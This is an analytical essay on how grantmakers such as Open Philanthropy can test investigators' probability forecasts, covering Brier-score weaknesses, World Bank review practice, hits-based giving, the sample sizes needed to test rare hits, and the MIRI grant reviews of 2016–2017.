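Even if the overdue grants were going badly, the Brier score might not show it. If events in the missing group happened ten percentage points less often than those in the resolved group at every stated probability, the mean score would hardly change, because scores for forecasts below 50% would improve about as much as scores for forecasts above 50% worsened. But the share of all events that happened would fall from 51% to 47%, and investigators would look a little too optimistic.

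### Why optimism couldn't be tested

Open Philanthropy records whether each forecast describes a good or bad outcome, so in principle it could test whether forecasters are optimistic, giving good outcomes too high a probability and bad ones too low. But only 2% of the forecasts described a bad outcome, which Prieto considered too few for a conclusion.

The test needs questions about both good and bad outcomes because people may also tend to overrate the chance of whatever event a question describes. If nearly every question describes a success, this tendency looks the same as optimism. The opposite tendency, to underrate the chance of any event described, can cancel out an investigator's optimism. The close match between the average forecast and the base rate suggests that the combined effect was small, but doesn't show how large each bias was.

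If 2% of the 743 resolved forecasts described bad events, only about 15 did. The difference between their average error and that of the other forecasts would be uncertain by about 24 percentage points either way at 95% confidence, even if all the outcomes were independent. With about 170 forecasts of each kind, that margin would shrink to ten points.

The funder could easily get that many by wording half of its questions as failures, for example "the grantee will hire fewer than two researchers by March". It could toss a coin to decide which ones. Prieto had occasionally seen forecasters who were well calibrated above 50% but gave probabilities that were too high below it. This evidence is only anecdotal, but it suggests that wording might matter.

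### The proposed remedies

The reader who worried about minor details suggested that one person write up the investigation and a colleague read it and ask for forecasts on whatever seemed most important to the decision. This would make it harder for the writer to pick easy questions or avoid the central ones.

Open Philanthropy was already trying something similar in 2022. Prieto thought it was too early to judge the results and expected it to be hard to expand, because people need a lot of context to suggest good questions, investigators had little time to provide it, and most of the information was confidential. But confidentiality is a weak objection to having a colleague write questions, since the person who approves the grant has to read the write-up anyway. That person could add one question in a few minutes.

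Drawing thresholds at random, as MaxRa did with a die, would take even less effort. Prieto found the idea interesting but didn't say whether the funder would adopt it. The investigator would still have some freedom to choose the subject and the range of possible numbers.

An outside person could also resolve the forecasts. Prieto acknowledged that outsiders might help with vague questions, rough probabilities and forecasts that staff had no time to resolve. But Prieto raised the same objections as to other kinds of outside help: confidentiality, outsiders' lack of background knowledge and the strain on grantees.

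A limited check would avoid most of these problems. A second staff member could re-resolve a random sample of forecasts from the investigator's notes, without seeing the stated probabilities or contacting the grantees. If this person checked 100 and agreed with every resolution, the true rate of disagreement would probably be below 3%. Reversing the resolutions of 3% of the 743 forecasts would change the mean score by only about 0.012 if the affected forecasts were all at 70% or 30%. The check would still depend on the investigator's own notes.

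Outsiders could instead forecast the same questions, as they can with those GiveWell (2024) posts on Metaculus. This would help show whether the questions were easy. If someone with only public information scored as well as the investigator, the investigator's inside knowledge evidently wasn't improving the forecasts.

A question's popularity among outside forecasters might also be a rough guide to its importance. According to Prieto, popular questions are worth more points on Metaculus and attract more money on prediction markets. Neither method works when each question gets only one forecast, as at Open Philanthropy. Popularity is also a poor measure of importance for a small grant that few outsiders have heard of.

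### How the World Bank checks its own ratings

The World Bank, which lends to the governments of developing countries, asks its project teams to rate their own completed projects. Its Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) then rates them all again. The IEG reviewer studies the team's report, interviews the last team leader and applies the same criteria. IEG completed 307 of these reviews in the 2025 financial year, according to its *IEG Annual Report 2025* (2025). IEG reports to the bank's board of directors, so the managers responsible for the projects don't oversee the reviewers.

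The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank monitoring weak* (2008) reported that the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) had found "significant differences" between the teams' ratings and the reviewers' ratings. IEG warned that over-optimism could keep the bank from spotting and fixing troubled projects quickly.

The bank's recent headline figures use only ratings that the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) has reviewed, so they don't show the size of this gap, and a foundation can't use them to work out how much to mark down its own staff's judgments. IEG's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2024* (2024) reports that 84% of the projects that closed in the 2023 financial year were rated at least "moderately satisfactory", and that the average rating was about 4.3 out of 6.

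The bank's procedure is more useful to foundations than its numbers, because it deals with several of Prieto's objections. IEG also reviews investments by the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that finances private companies, and keeps those reviews confidential because they contain proprietary information. For government projects, its reviewers work from documents and question the bank's team leader, so the borrower doesn't have to answer another round of questions.

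A foundation could also check only a sample of its forecasts. The World Bank Group's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) has reviewed a random sample of about 40% of the International Finance Corporation's mature investments, though the two organizations now plan to cover all of them. IEG's *FY27 Work Program and Budget and FY28-29 Indicative Plan* requests $50 million for the 2027 financial year, which also pays for large studies and for training in other countries. IEG's share of the World Bank Group's administrative budget was 0.91% in 2026. A similar share of the staff at a 150-person foundation would be one or two people. About 220 of Open Philanthropy's forecasts came due in an average year, so one person could probably recheck a good sample of them part-time.

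The bank's experience also suggests that funders should worry about overdue forecasts. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2023* (2023) explains that projects whose reviews take longer tend to get lower ratings. According to the concept note for *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2025* (2025), the average rating for projects that closed in the 2019 financial year fell from 4.1 in the 2020 report to 4.0 in the 2023 report, after more late reviews came in. This is a reason not to assume that the missing outcomes resemble the known ones, although the drop is small and a bad project doesn't necessarily mean a bad forecast.

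Independent reviewers don't solve the problem of question selection. At the World Bank, they judge projects against the projects' stated objectives, and the bank's Independent Evaluation Group warns that a project with modest objectives can count as successful without evidence that it improved people's lives. A team that promises only to build schools can get a good rating even if the children learn nothing more. Likewise, a foundation could hire an impartial person to resolve its forecasts and still learn little if its investigators had asked only about hiring plans. World Bank reviewers also depend on the evidence that project teams collect, and more than a third of the bank's projects had inadequate monitoring.

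Checking can also change how staff behave. Even the Independent Evaluation Group's (IEG's) own *Self-Evaluation and Learning* suggests that managers pay less attention to ratings and to the "disconnect" with IEG, and reward learning instead. Most staff didn't regard the bank's self-evaluation systems as a source of timely and credible information, according to IEG's *Evaluation Scope and Evidence Base*. If a foundation penalized investigators whenever a checker overruled them, they might write safer questions. It would do better to use the disagreements to find badly worded questions and to estimate how far its published score could be off.

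## Can accurate milestone forecasts show that grants did good?

A resolved milestone forecast can show that a grantee did what the investigator predicted. Even if the investigator gets a perfect score on every milestone, the scores can't show that the grant caused the results or that the results were worth the money.

Suppose a funder gives a research institute $500,000. The investigator is certain that within two years the institute will hire two researchers, publish three papers and hold a workshop. All three things happen, so the Brier score is 0. It would be 0 in any of these cases:

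| What happened | Did the grant cause the work? | Was it worth $500,000? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another donor would have paid for the same work | No | Probably not | 0 |
| Nobody else would have paid, but nobody used the work | Yes | No | 0 |
| Nobody else would have paid, and the work helped a government prevent an epidemic | Yes | Yes | 0 |

GiveWell's chlorine dispensers came close to the second case: Evidence Action installed them as planned, but few people used them.

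### Cause and importance

An investigator could forecast the grant's effect directly, for example by giving a milestone an 80% chance with the grant and a 30% chance without it. But once the funder has made the grant, only the 80% forecast can resolve. In 2016 Open Philanthropy warned that funding work that suits another funder may only speed it up slightly. The work would then reach its milestones on time even though the grant had achieved little.

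Rejected applicants offer a rough comparison group for grantees. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) examines more than 8,000 young companies that a Chicago venture capital firm considered between 2015 and 2021. The firm analysed 366 of them in depth and invested in 114. Of the companies it analysed and turned down, 60% still raised at least $1 million in venture capital, and 15% raised at least $10 million. Of those it invested in, 32% raised more than $10 million. The firm may have picked better companies or helped them grow. Jang and Kaplan think picking is the likelier explanation, partly because the firm didn't focus on giving operational help. A foundation that compared its grantees with rejected applicants would also struggle to separate these two explanations, unless it chose among borderline applicants at random.

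Whether a grant was worth the money depends on how much its results matter, which a Brier score doesn't measure. Prieto told the 2022 workshop that good foresight doesn't guarantee good decisions because "the probability of an event is unrelated to its importance". In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) describes a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets on a fall. The bet is consistent with the forecast because a fall, though unlikely, would be very large.

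Prieto's "silver standard" argument for checking forecasts anyway is reasonable when a funder can't measure its impact, especially if the aim is to detect failure. An institute that hires nobody is unlikely to produce the research that justified the grant, so missing its hiring milestone is strong evidence against the grant, while meeting it is only weak evidence in the grant's favour. Not everyone at Open Philanthropy found the exercise valuable. One reason Prieto gave is that the questions that are easiest to resolve are often not the ones that matter most.

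### The case for hits

The problem is worst for funders who expect most of their impact to come from a few grants. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, made the case for this approach in the funder's 2016 post on hits-based giving. He argued that a funder should maximize expected value, the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. He gave three reasons why this will often favour risky grants.

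Karnofsky's first argument was historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that helped start the Green Revolution, which people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick was reportedly the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. One such success could make up for many failures. Karnofsky also argued that philanthropists are well placed to take risks because they don't need to make a profit or justify their work to a wide audience. Finally, he noted that venture capital already relies on a few large successes to make up for many failures.

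Investment records support that last claim. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) looked at American start-ups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all gross returns.

Karnofsky concluded that a funder looking for hits shouldn't insist on strong evidence, a high probability of success or expert agreement, and that it shouldn't expect to justify every grant fully in writing. This makes the approach hard to criticise from outside, because a good long shot and a bad one can look alike for years.

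The historical argument is open to survivorship bias, since people remember successes like the Green Revolution and forget the failures. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this but replied that its examples didn't come from a huge pool, because each philanthropist was already among the most prominent in their field. That weakens the objection a little, but it doesn't show how many of those philanthropists' other grants failed.

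Coefficient Giving is more cautious in its current version of the argument. It suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and considers this a practical reason to prefer safer grants in some cases. It lists several hits, including support from 2017 for David Baker's protein design laboratory (Baker won a Nobel Prize in 2024), and disappointments such as gene-drive research against malaria that hasn't yet saved lives. It doesn't report what chance of success its investigators gave any of these grants beforehand.

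A grant's chance of achieving its goal matters more than any milestone. If the risky grant in the funder's own example has a 5% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, rather than the 10% the funder assumed, its expected benefit is half what the funder thought, even if the grantee hires everyone on time and publishes every report.

### Why the Brier score barely notices

Suppose an event has a true chance q and the investigator states p. By the same algebra that splits the Brier score into its parts, the expected score is:

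q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

If a milestone's true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Even a perfect forecaster can't avoid the first term. The second term, the penalty for stating the wrong probability, depends on the difference between p and q, whereas the relative error in a long shot's estimated value depends on their ratio.

| Stated chance | True chance | Penalty | Overestimate of the grant's value |
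|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.0001 | 100% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.0025 | 100% |
| 60% | 50% | 0.01 | 20% |
| 90% | 80% | 0.01 | 12.5% |

Saying 2% instead of 1% doubles the grant's estimated value, but costs a hundredth as much as saying 60% instead of 50%.

Chance can easily outweigh such a small penalty. When the true chance of success is 1%, an investigator who says 2% scores 0.0003 worse on each failure than one who says 1%, but 0.0197 better on each success. One success in 66 grants is enough to give the exaggerator the better total score, and 66 such grants will produce at least one success almost half the time.

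Adding forecasts that overstate the chances of unlikely outcomes can even improve an investigator's average score. Saying 10% when the truth is 5% gives an expected score of 0.05, far better than Open Philanthropy's mean of 0.217. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves a more general result: a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and has an average score of p(1 − p) should add only questions with a true chance below p or above 1 − p. For an average of 0.217, those thresholds are about 32% and 68%.

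*The problem with the Brier score* objects to the score for this reason, arguing that people intuitively judge small probabilities by ratios. If the true chance of a hit is 1%, calling it impossible worsens the expected score by 0.0001 compared with forecasting 1%, while saying 3% worsens it by 0.0004. An investigator who would dismiss the grant as worthless therefore gets a better expected score than one who would overvalue it threefold.

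A logarithmic score, based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, reduces this problem. Under that score, the expected penalty for saying 60% when the true probability is 50% is about 6.5 times the penalty for saying 2% when it is 1%, rather than 100 times. The score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% for something that then happens. But changing the score doesn't add information, so if hits are rare, a funder still needs a lot of grants to find out how rare they are.

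### How many grants would it take?

Suppose a funder makes 30 independent grants and gives each a 10% chance of being a hit. If that estimate is right, the chance of no hits is 0.9³⁰, or 4.2%, so getting none would be fairly strong evidence that the funder was too optimistic. But if the true chance were 5%, the funder would still have a 79% chance of at least one hit. A single hit wouldn't be enough to reject the 10% estimate, because one or none would occur 18% of the time even if the estimate were right.

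NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the American standards institute's statistics handbook, gives a formula for a more reliable test. Let p₀ be the claimed chance and p₁ the true one. Suppose the funder accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a correct claim and wants an 80% chance of detecting a false one. The number of grants it needs is:

N = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

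The formula gives about 183 grants for a claimed 10% and a true 5%, and about 986 for a claimed 2% and a true 1%. It relies on an approximation, but exact calculations give similar results, about 180 and 970.

With 180 grants, the funder would expect 18 hits and would reject its 10% estimate if it got 11 or fewer. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants in its history. If its managers had made the same claim about every grant and all the outcomes were known, that would have been enough to test a 10% claim but not quite enough to test a 2% claim.

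Researchers who study rare disasters face the same problem. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking, before looking at outcomes, whether the expected amount of data would be enough to distinguish between the forecasts. One example uses events with a 0.1% chance of occurring and between 2,000 and 20,000 observations.

### Shared causes

These sample sizes assume that the grants succeed or fail independently. Grants in one field often don't, because they may rely on the same scientific idea, government or few grantees. If the 30 grants formed three groups of ten, and the grants in each group all succeeded or all failed, the chance of no hits would be 73% (0.9³) instead of 4%.

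If grants came in groups of ten and the outcomes within each group had a weaker correlation of 0.1, the funder would still need about 1.9 times as many grants, or about 340 instead of 180.

Banks have studied this closely because few of their best borrowers default, but a recession can make many default at once. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) considers 300 loans with no defaults. If defaults are independent, a bank can be 95% confident that the true default rate is below 0.99%. If defaults are correlated because borrowers depend on the same economic conditions, the limit rises to 2.78%, assuming the minimum correlation that banking rules used for companies.

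The same thing happens when events are more frequent than expected. Tasche (2003), in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, calculates how many defaults among 1,000 loans would contradict a forecast default rate of 1% or less. The number is 15 if the defaults are independent. Depending on the method of calculation, it is 24 or 25 if they depend weakly on a common factor, and 39 to 42 if they depend on it strongly. Similarly, if a foundation's grants have more hits than expected, this may reflect one lucky bet on a field rather than good judgment about each grant.

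Making more grants doesn't solve the problem when one cause affects all of them. For example, if all of a funder's AI safety grants depend on the same view of how AI will develop, a thousand grants may test that view only once.

### The argument over success rates

A funder could count how many of its grants succeed instead of forecasting probabilities. Sempere put the Long-Term Future Fund's success rate at 30–40%, which some people thought was too low and others too high. The figure led to a long forum discussion of whether counting successes can work.

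One participant found it odd to be encouraged by a lower success rate, and worked out when it would make sense. Suppose every project is a "golden ticket", a "sure thing" or a "dud". If sure things are worth much less than the average of golden tickets and duds, a fund with few successes may be doing well because it is avoiding sure things. But real projects rarely fit these three types. A research group on AI governance, for example, could have small, medium or enormous effects. If it fails repeatedly, a funder should usually become less optimistic about it.

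Another participant replied that a high success rate may still be a warning, because a fund that favours applications that look typical and safe may be excluding the most valuable ones. If those are valuable enough, the fund could in theory do worse than one that chose by lottery, though the participant thought this implausible for the Long-Term Future Fund.

Both arguments can be right, because a success rate doesn't measure how large the successes are. Two funds could each make 20 grants, of which seven succeed. At the first fund, each success is worth 1 unit, for a total of 7. At the second, six are worth 1 and one is worth 100, for a total of 106. Both funds have a 35% success rate, but the second has done about 15 times as much good. Sempere's categories would allow a single grant to have produced 99% of the impact of the fund he evaluated, possibly a grant he rated as less successful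 than hoped.

Participants suggested adding a category for grants that did extremely well. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, had already proposed studying how often this kind of giving produces hits, and offered $1,500 for the work. Counting hits would be more relevant than counting successes, but the sample-size problem would remain.

Even a good estimate of every grant's impact might not answer the question. Suppose a fund expected the best fifth of its grants to produce 80% of the value, but that fifth produced only 50%. Very large successes might be less common than the fund thought, its selection process might be missing them, or the fund might have been unlucky.

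### Intermediate signs

A funder can learn from a project before it succeeds. Kerr and colleagues describe a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so it loses $10 on average. If a preliminary experiment has a 10% chance of a good result, and a good result raises the project's chance of success to 10%, then continuing after a good result is worth $890 on average. The experiment is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than $89.

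A funder could separately forecast whether a grant will show an early good sign and whether a grant that shows the sign will become a hit. The first forecast would resolve sooner and give the funder earlier feedback, and about 180 grants would be enough to tell a 10% chance of a good sign from a 5% chance. Testing the second forecast would take about 180 grants that had already shown the sign, or about 1,800 grants in total if 10% of them show it.

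Venture capital offers some evidence about that link. In Jang and Kaplan's data, half of the 26 investments in companies that raised at least $10 million were worth more than three times their cost, compared with about 10% of the 63 investments in companies that raised less. Raising $10 million was therefore a useful sign, but the investment with the highest return was in a company that raised less than $1 million and then sold for almost 70 times what the firm had invested.

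The qualities that predict an early milestone may also differ from those that predict a hit. The firm's scores for a company's team were the best predictor of whether it would raise $1 million, but they didn't predict whether it would raise more than $10 million. The firm's scores for the product and the market were better predictors of that. A foundation could likewise become good at forecasting first-year milestones by focusing on things that matter little in the long run.

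### Forecasts of how much good a grant will do

Yes-or-no forecasts of hits also leave out how big the hits are. Suppose an investigator correctly gives a 10% chance that a grant will prevent more than 5,000 deaths. If outcomes above that threshold follow a power law with tail exponent α, their average size is α/(α − 1) times the threshold. A lower α makes enormous outcomes more likely. With α = 2, the average hit prevents 10,000 deaths. With α = 1.15, a value Taleb uses in an illustration, it prevents about 38,000. The forecast and its expected Brier score are the same in both cases.

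Investigators could instead forecast a range, such as a 90% chance that a grant will prevent between 100 and 20,000 deaths. If they are well calibrated, about nine in ten of these ranges will contain the result. This works where someone can estimate the result, as GiveWell does in its lookbacks, but estimating it is much harder for AI safety research.

*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022) asked six researchers to estimate how valuable nine grants had been relative to one another. They first compared pairs of grants in an app. Most then made a second set of estimates by comparing groups of grants to a common reference point, such as a year of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The 90% ranges that one person gave for the same grant under the two methods often didn't overlap.

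After an hour's discussion, the researchers' estimates mostly agreed, perhaps because they had shared what they knew or because of social pressure. Many thought one grant accounted for most of the total value, which fits the argument for hits-based giving. But if experts can't give consistent estimates of a grant's value four years later, a funder has no reliable result to score its original forecast against.

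### Pooling grants

Several funders could combine their forecasts to get a larger sample. Funders linked to effective altruism make 300 to 1,000 grants a year, according to a guess in the experiment's write-up. If they all recorded each grant's chance of being a hit, they could have enough forecasts to test a 10% estimate within a year or so of grantmaking and a 2% estimate within one to four years, though they would then have to wait for the outcomes.

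They would also need a common definition of a hit. Coefficient Giving states that it doesn't fund a project unless it is sure what success would look like, so its investigators should be able to describe a hit in advance, but hits for a malaria programme and an AI policy institute may have little in common. Funders in the same field often support the same organizations and share the same ideas, so 1,000 pooled grants could provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent ones.

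### Forecasts over decades

Hits may take decades to appear, and there is little good evidence on forecasts that far ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies of forecasts made at least ten years in advance and commissioned a new one, but found it difficult to learn much from any of them.

Many of the old forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000, which could mean a universal vaccine or just wide use of several ordinary ones. Others were clear but hard to check. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the researchers found no figures for that exact year. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple forecasting method to compare their results with, so nobody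 could tell whether the questions had been easy.

Tetlock's studies of political experts avoided most of these problems and included questions up to 25 years ahead, but the main results, published in 2005, mostly covered periods of five years or less. The experts' accuracy fell towards chance over that time, though by less than Muehlhauser had assumed.

It is also unclear how far such results apply to grants. Tetlock chose questions with clear answers. Muehlhauser wrote that most of Open Philanthropy's forecasts were imprecise, because the factors that matter most to a grant decision are nearly impossible, or too much work, to state precisely. He expected this imprecision to make the forecasts less accurate than those of Tetlock's experts, other things being equal.

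Open Philanthropy planned to keep making long-range forecasts so it could eventually learn from its own record. Any ten-year forecasts from its first year of recording came due in 2026, but it doesn't appear to have published the results.

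## Can forecasts test a bet on a researcher's reputation?

Most forecasts that funders write about a trusted researcher can test only whether the trust lasts. One of Open Philanthropy's sample forecasts gave a 75% chance that an expert the funder trusts would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. If the funder had made the grant because that expert already admired the researcher, the expert's opinion would be both the reason for the grant and the evidence that it had gone well. Another sample forecast gave an 80% chance that the funder would want to renew a grant. A renewal forecast is circular in the same way if the staff and advisers who backed the grant also decide whether to renew it.

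### Lasting opinions and correct ones

An adviser's opinion of a researcher depends on the quality of the work, the adviser's lasting tastes and assumptions, and passing influences such as the paper they read last. The table compares two invented advisers, on the assumption that these three factors are independent and that the first two don't change over two years.

| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
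| Share of variation in opinions due to quality | 60% | 20% |
| Share due to lasting taste | 20% | 60% |
| Share due to passing influences | 20% | 20% |
| Correlation between opinions two years apart | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correlation between opinion and quality | 0.77 | 0.45 |

The two advisers are equally consistent, so an investigator could predict their later opinions equally well. But A is a much better judge of research than B, and forecasts about their opinions would not reveal this difference, however many the investigator made.

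The funder can still learn from such forecasts. A forecast may fail because the researcher leaves the field or produces nothing, or because the adviser reads the new papers and changes their mind. If it comes true, the funder learns that none of this happened.

A 2017 grant shows how the circle can arise. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, the funder recommended $1,337,600 over four years for Liang, a computer science professor, and three graduate students to work on AI safety. Two of the funder's technical advisers had read the proposal and recommended the grant. After four years, the funder would decide whether to renew based on its technical advisers' evaluation of the work and of Liang's next steps, and on its own view of how well the programme had brought students into the field. It was "optimistic" about renewing but gave no probability.

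If the grant investigator, Daniel Dewey, had forecast an 80% chance of renewal, the forecast would mostly have been about whether Liang would decide the field suited him and his students, rather than about the quality of the research. Open Philanthropy thought the most likely reason not to renew was that he might decide it didn't. The advisers would at least have had four years of new papers to judge, but they would also have had many conversations with Liang, who had already persuaded Dewey that one line of research was promising. An adviser might come to agree with Liang because he was right or because they had spent a lot of time talking.

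A better question for the funder to forecast would have been whether at least two of the three students would be working on AI safety a year after leaving Stanford. Anyone could have resolved it with an online search.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2016

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wrote about the dangers of advanced AI years before most academics took an interest. By 2016 it was spending about $2 million a year, mainly on a theoretical programme called Agent Foundations. Much of this work concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check.

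Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate, so it set up an unusually thorough review. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, partly to see what an extra hire might contribute. Each of the first four results went to two of four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from eight academics. Only Christiano and Dewey reviewed the fifth result, on "logical induction", because it was unpublished and confidential. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

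The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summarised its advisers' view by comparing the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that its research agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy could fund.

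The funder decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but it still gave $500,000. It thought that its assessment might be wrong, that MIRI would bring more people and more varied ideas into the field, and that MIRI's newer machine learning research might turn out better. Its advisers and decision-makers also agreed that MIRI deserved some support for describing the problem of aligning AI with human values so early. Part of the money was compensation for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

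The funder therefore made the grant partly out of trust in an organization whose main work had not convinced it. The grant was also partly a reward for past work, and forecasts cannot test that reason for giving. The funder wrote that there was "a strong chance" it would renew the grant the next year, but did not give a probability.

### MIRI's forecasts of its own reviews

Before the external reviews, Nick Beckstead, the grant's main investigator, asked MIRI to predict them. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, estimated the probabilities that reviewers' response to each paper would be "bad", "meh" or "good". He later published these predictions in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016). The last column is based on the reviews in that document and on the funder's summary.

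| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | One reviewer was unexcited by the problems but liked the general area, and the other was "not extremely impressed" |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 35% | 57% | 8% | One reviewer found problems in the proofs, and the other thought the paper added very little |
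| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | The reviewer considered it technically impressive |

These forecasts of expert opinion have probabilities attached, but they are still hard to score because nobody had defined what counted as a "good" response. The Brier score for the four "good" forecasts is 0.030 if no paper got a "good" response, 0.230 if only the last paper did, and 0.355 if *Optimal Predictors* did as well. Reading one response generously or strictly changes the score more than any plausible difference in forecasting skill would.

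Soares also said he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One external reviewer wrote that a proof had problems and did not establish its result, though the problems could probably be fixed with considerable effort. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications.

MIRI's most important prediction, as Open Philanthropy reports it, was that reviewers were fairly unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress.

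If MIRI was right, the reviews were weak evidence. Suppose the funder initially saw a 30% chance that the progress was real. If reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time when progress was real and 90% of the time when it wasn't, their verdict should lower that chance only to about 28%. If they would be unimpressed by real progress only 30% of the time, the chance should fall to about 13%. The funder's conclusion thus depended on how well outsiders could recognise good work of this kind, which the review couldn't establish.

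Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior MIRI researcher, had gone further in an email that Soares reprinted. He argued that the ideas that eventually make AI safe will probably be very simple at their core, so they would seem obvious to a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years. Difficult-looking mathematics would be a sign that the researchers were still confused. He may be right, and simple ideas often do look obvious afterwards. But his argument leaves a funder without a test, since he would expect the reviewer to be unimpressed whether the research was good or bad.

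The advisers' disagreement raised a similar difficulty. Christiano had thought about these questions the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that his optimism might reflect a deeper understanding of the problem. But Christiano had also collaborated with MIRI, and collaborators can come to share assumptions as well as insights.

### One very good review

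In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier rate. One of the two main reasons it gave for renewing and increasing its support sooner than expected was that it had made more AI grants since 2016, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

The other was a machine learning researcher's very positive review of the logical induction work. The researcher was interested in AI safety and highly regarded in the field, and at least one of the funder's close advisers rated them as outstanding. The funder had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's research. The balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it now thought there was a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely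 valuable.

How much one enthusiastic reviewer should count depends on how many people the funder consulted. If one in ten equally respected researchers would have praised the paper whatever its merits, a funder that asked ten would find at least one admirer about 65% of the time. Open Philanthropy didn't report how many it asked. The reviewer's standing also rested partly on a close adviser's rating, so the funder was again relying on one trusted person's opinion of another.

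Still, the review was better evidence than another favourable opinion from an existing supporter would have been. The reviewer's reputation came from mainstream machine learning, where MIRI had little standing. The review also concerned a finished result, which MIRI had told the funder in 2016 was more impressive than its older work.

Other donors' donations were not an independent test either. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* explains that the increase depended on MIRI raising the other half of its budget elsewhere. A forecast that MIRI would raise the money could have come true partly because donors saw the grant as an endorsement. The funder knew its grants sent this signal, and had chosen the $500,000 figure in 2016 to convey its attitude accurately.

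Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years. The funder's view of the basic pros and cons had changed little, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy also lists a 2020 grant of $7,703,750. The four general support grants total about $14.6 million.

An investigator who had given each of the three renewals an 80% chance would therefore have scored an excellent 0.04, even though the funder's advisers were, on balance, still sceptical of the research at the 2017 renewal.

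### Forecasts that could have tested the judgment

Open Philanthropy wrote that to renew the grant two years later, it would probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case for MIRI's theoretical work, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. These conditions are sensible but very flexible, and Open Philanthropy itself would decide whether MIRI had met them. The table lists forecasts that staff could have made instead in September 2016.

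| Possible forecast | Who could resolve it | What it would have tested |
|---|---|---|
| By December 2017, at least three of five machine learning researchers, drawn by lot from a list agreed with MIRI, will rate the logical induction paper above a typical conference paper | The five researchers | Whether the 2016 review had underrated MIRI's technical ability |
| By September 2018, the machine learning agenda will produce at least two papers at peer-reviewed conferences | Anyone | Whether MIRI could do research that the funder doubted it was suited to |
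| By September 2021, researchers with no link to MIRI will build on logical induction in at least five papers | Anyone with a citation database | Whether other people found the work useful |
| By September 2021, MIRI will solve one of three named open problems, by criteria written down now | A mathematician chosen in advance | Whether the agenda was making progress on its own terms |

The last forecast addresses MIRI's complaint that outsiders lacked the background to judge its choice of problems. Soares hoped that this choice would become easier to judge as MIRI built a record of solving its problems or failing to. MIRI could have named the problems, and the funder could have stated the probability that MIRI would solve them.

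A simple forecast of the 2017 review would also have been informative. If the funder had given a 10% chance that a leading machine learning researcher would strongly praise the work within a year, the review would have been a surprise and a good reason to reconsider. A forecast of 60% would have made it a much weaker reason.

None of these forecasts would have shown whether the research reduced the risk from AI. Open Philanthropy reported a strong consensus among its advisers that the theoretical work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Staff could have given that scenario a probability in 2016, and the forecast would resolve by 2036. But many grants would share that single outcome.

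### Can expert judges pick productive research?

The circularity would matter less if trusted experts were usually right. The largest body of evidence on this comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where panels of scientists score applications for medical research grants. The agency gives each application a percentile rank against others the same panel reviewed, with 0 being the best.

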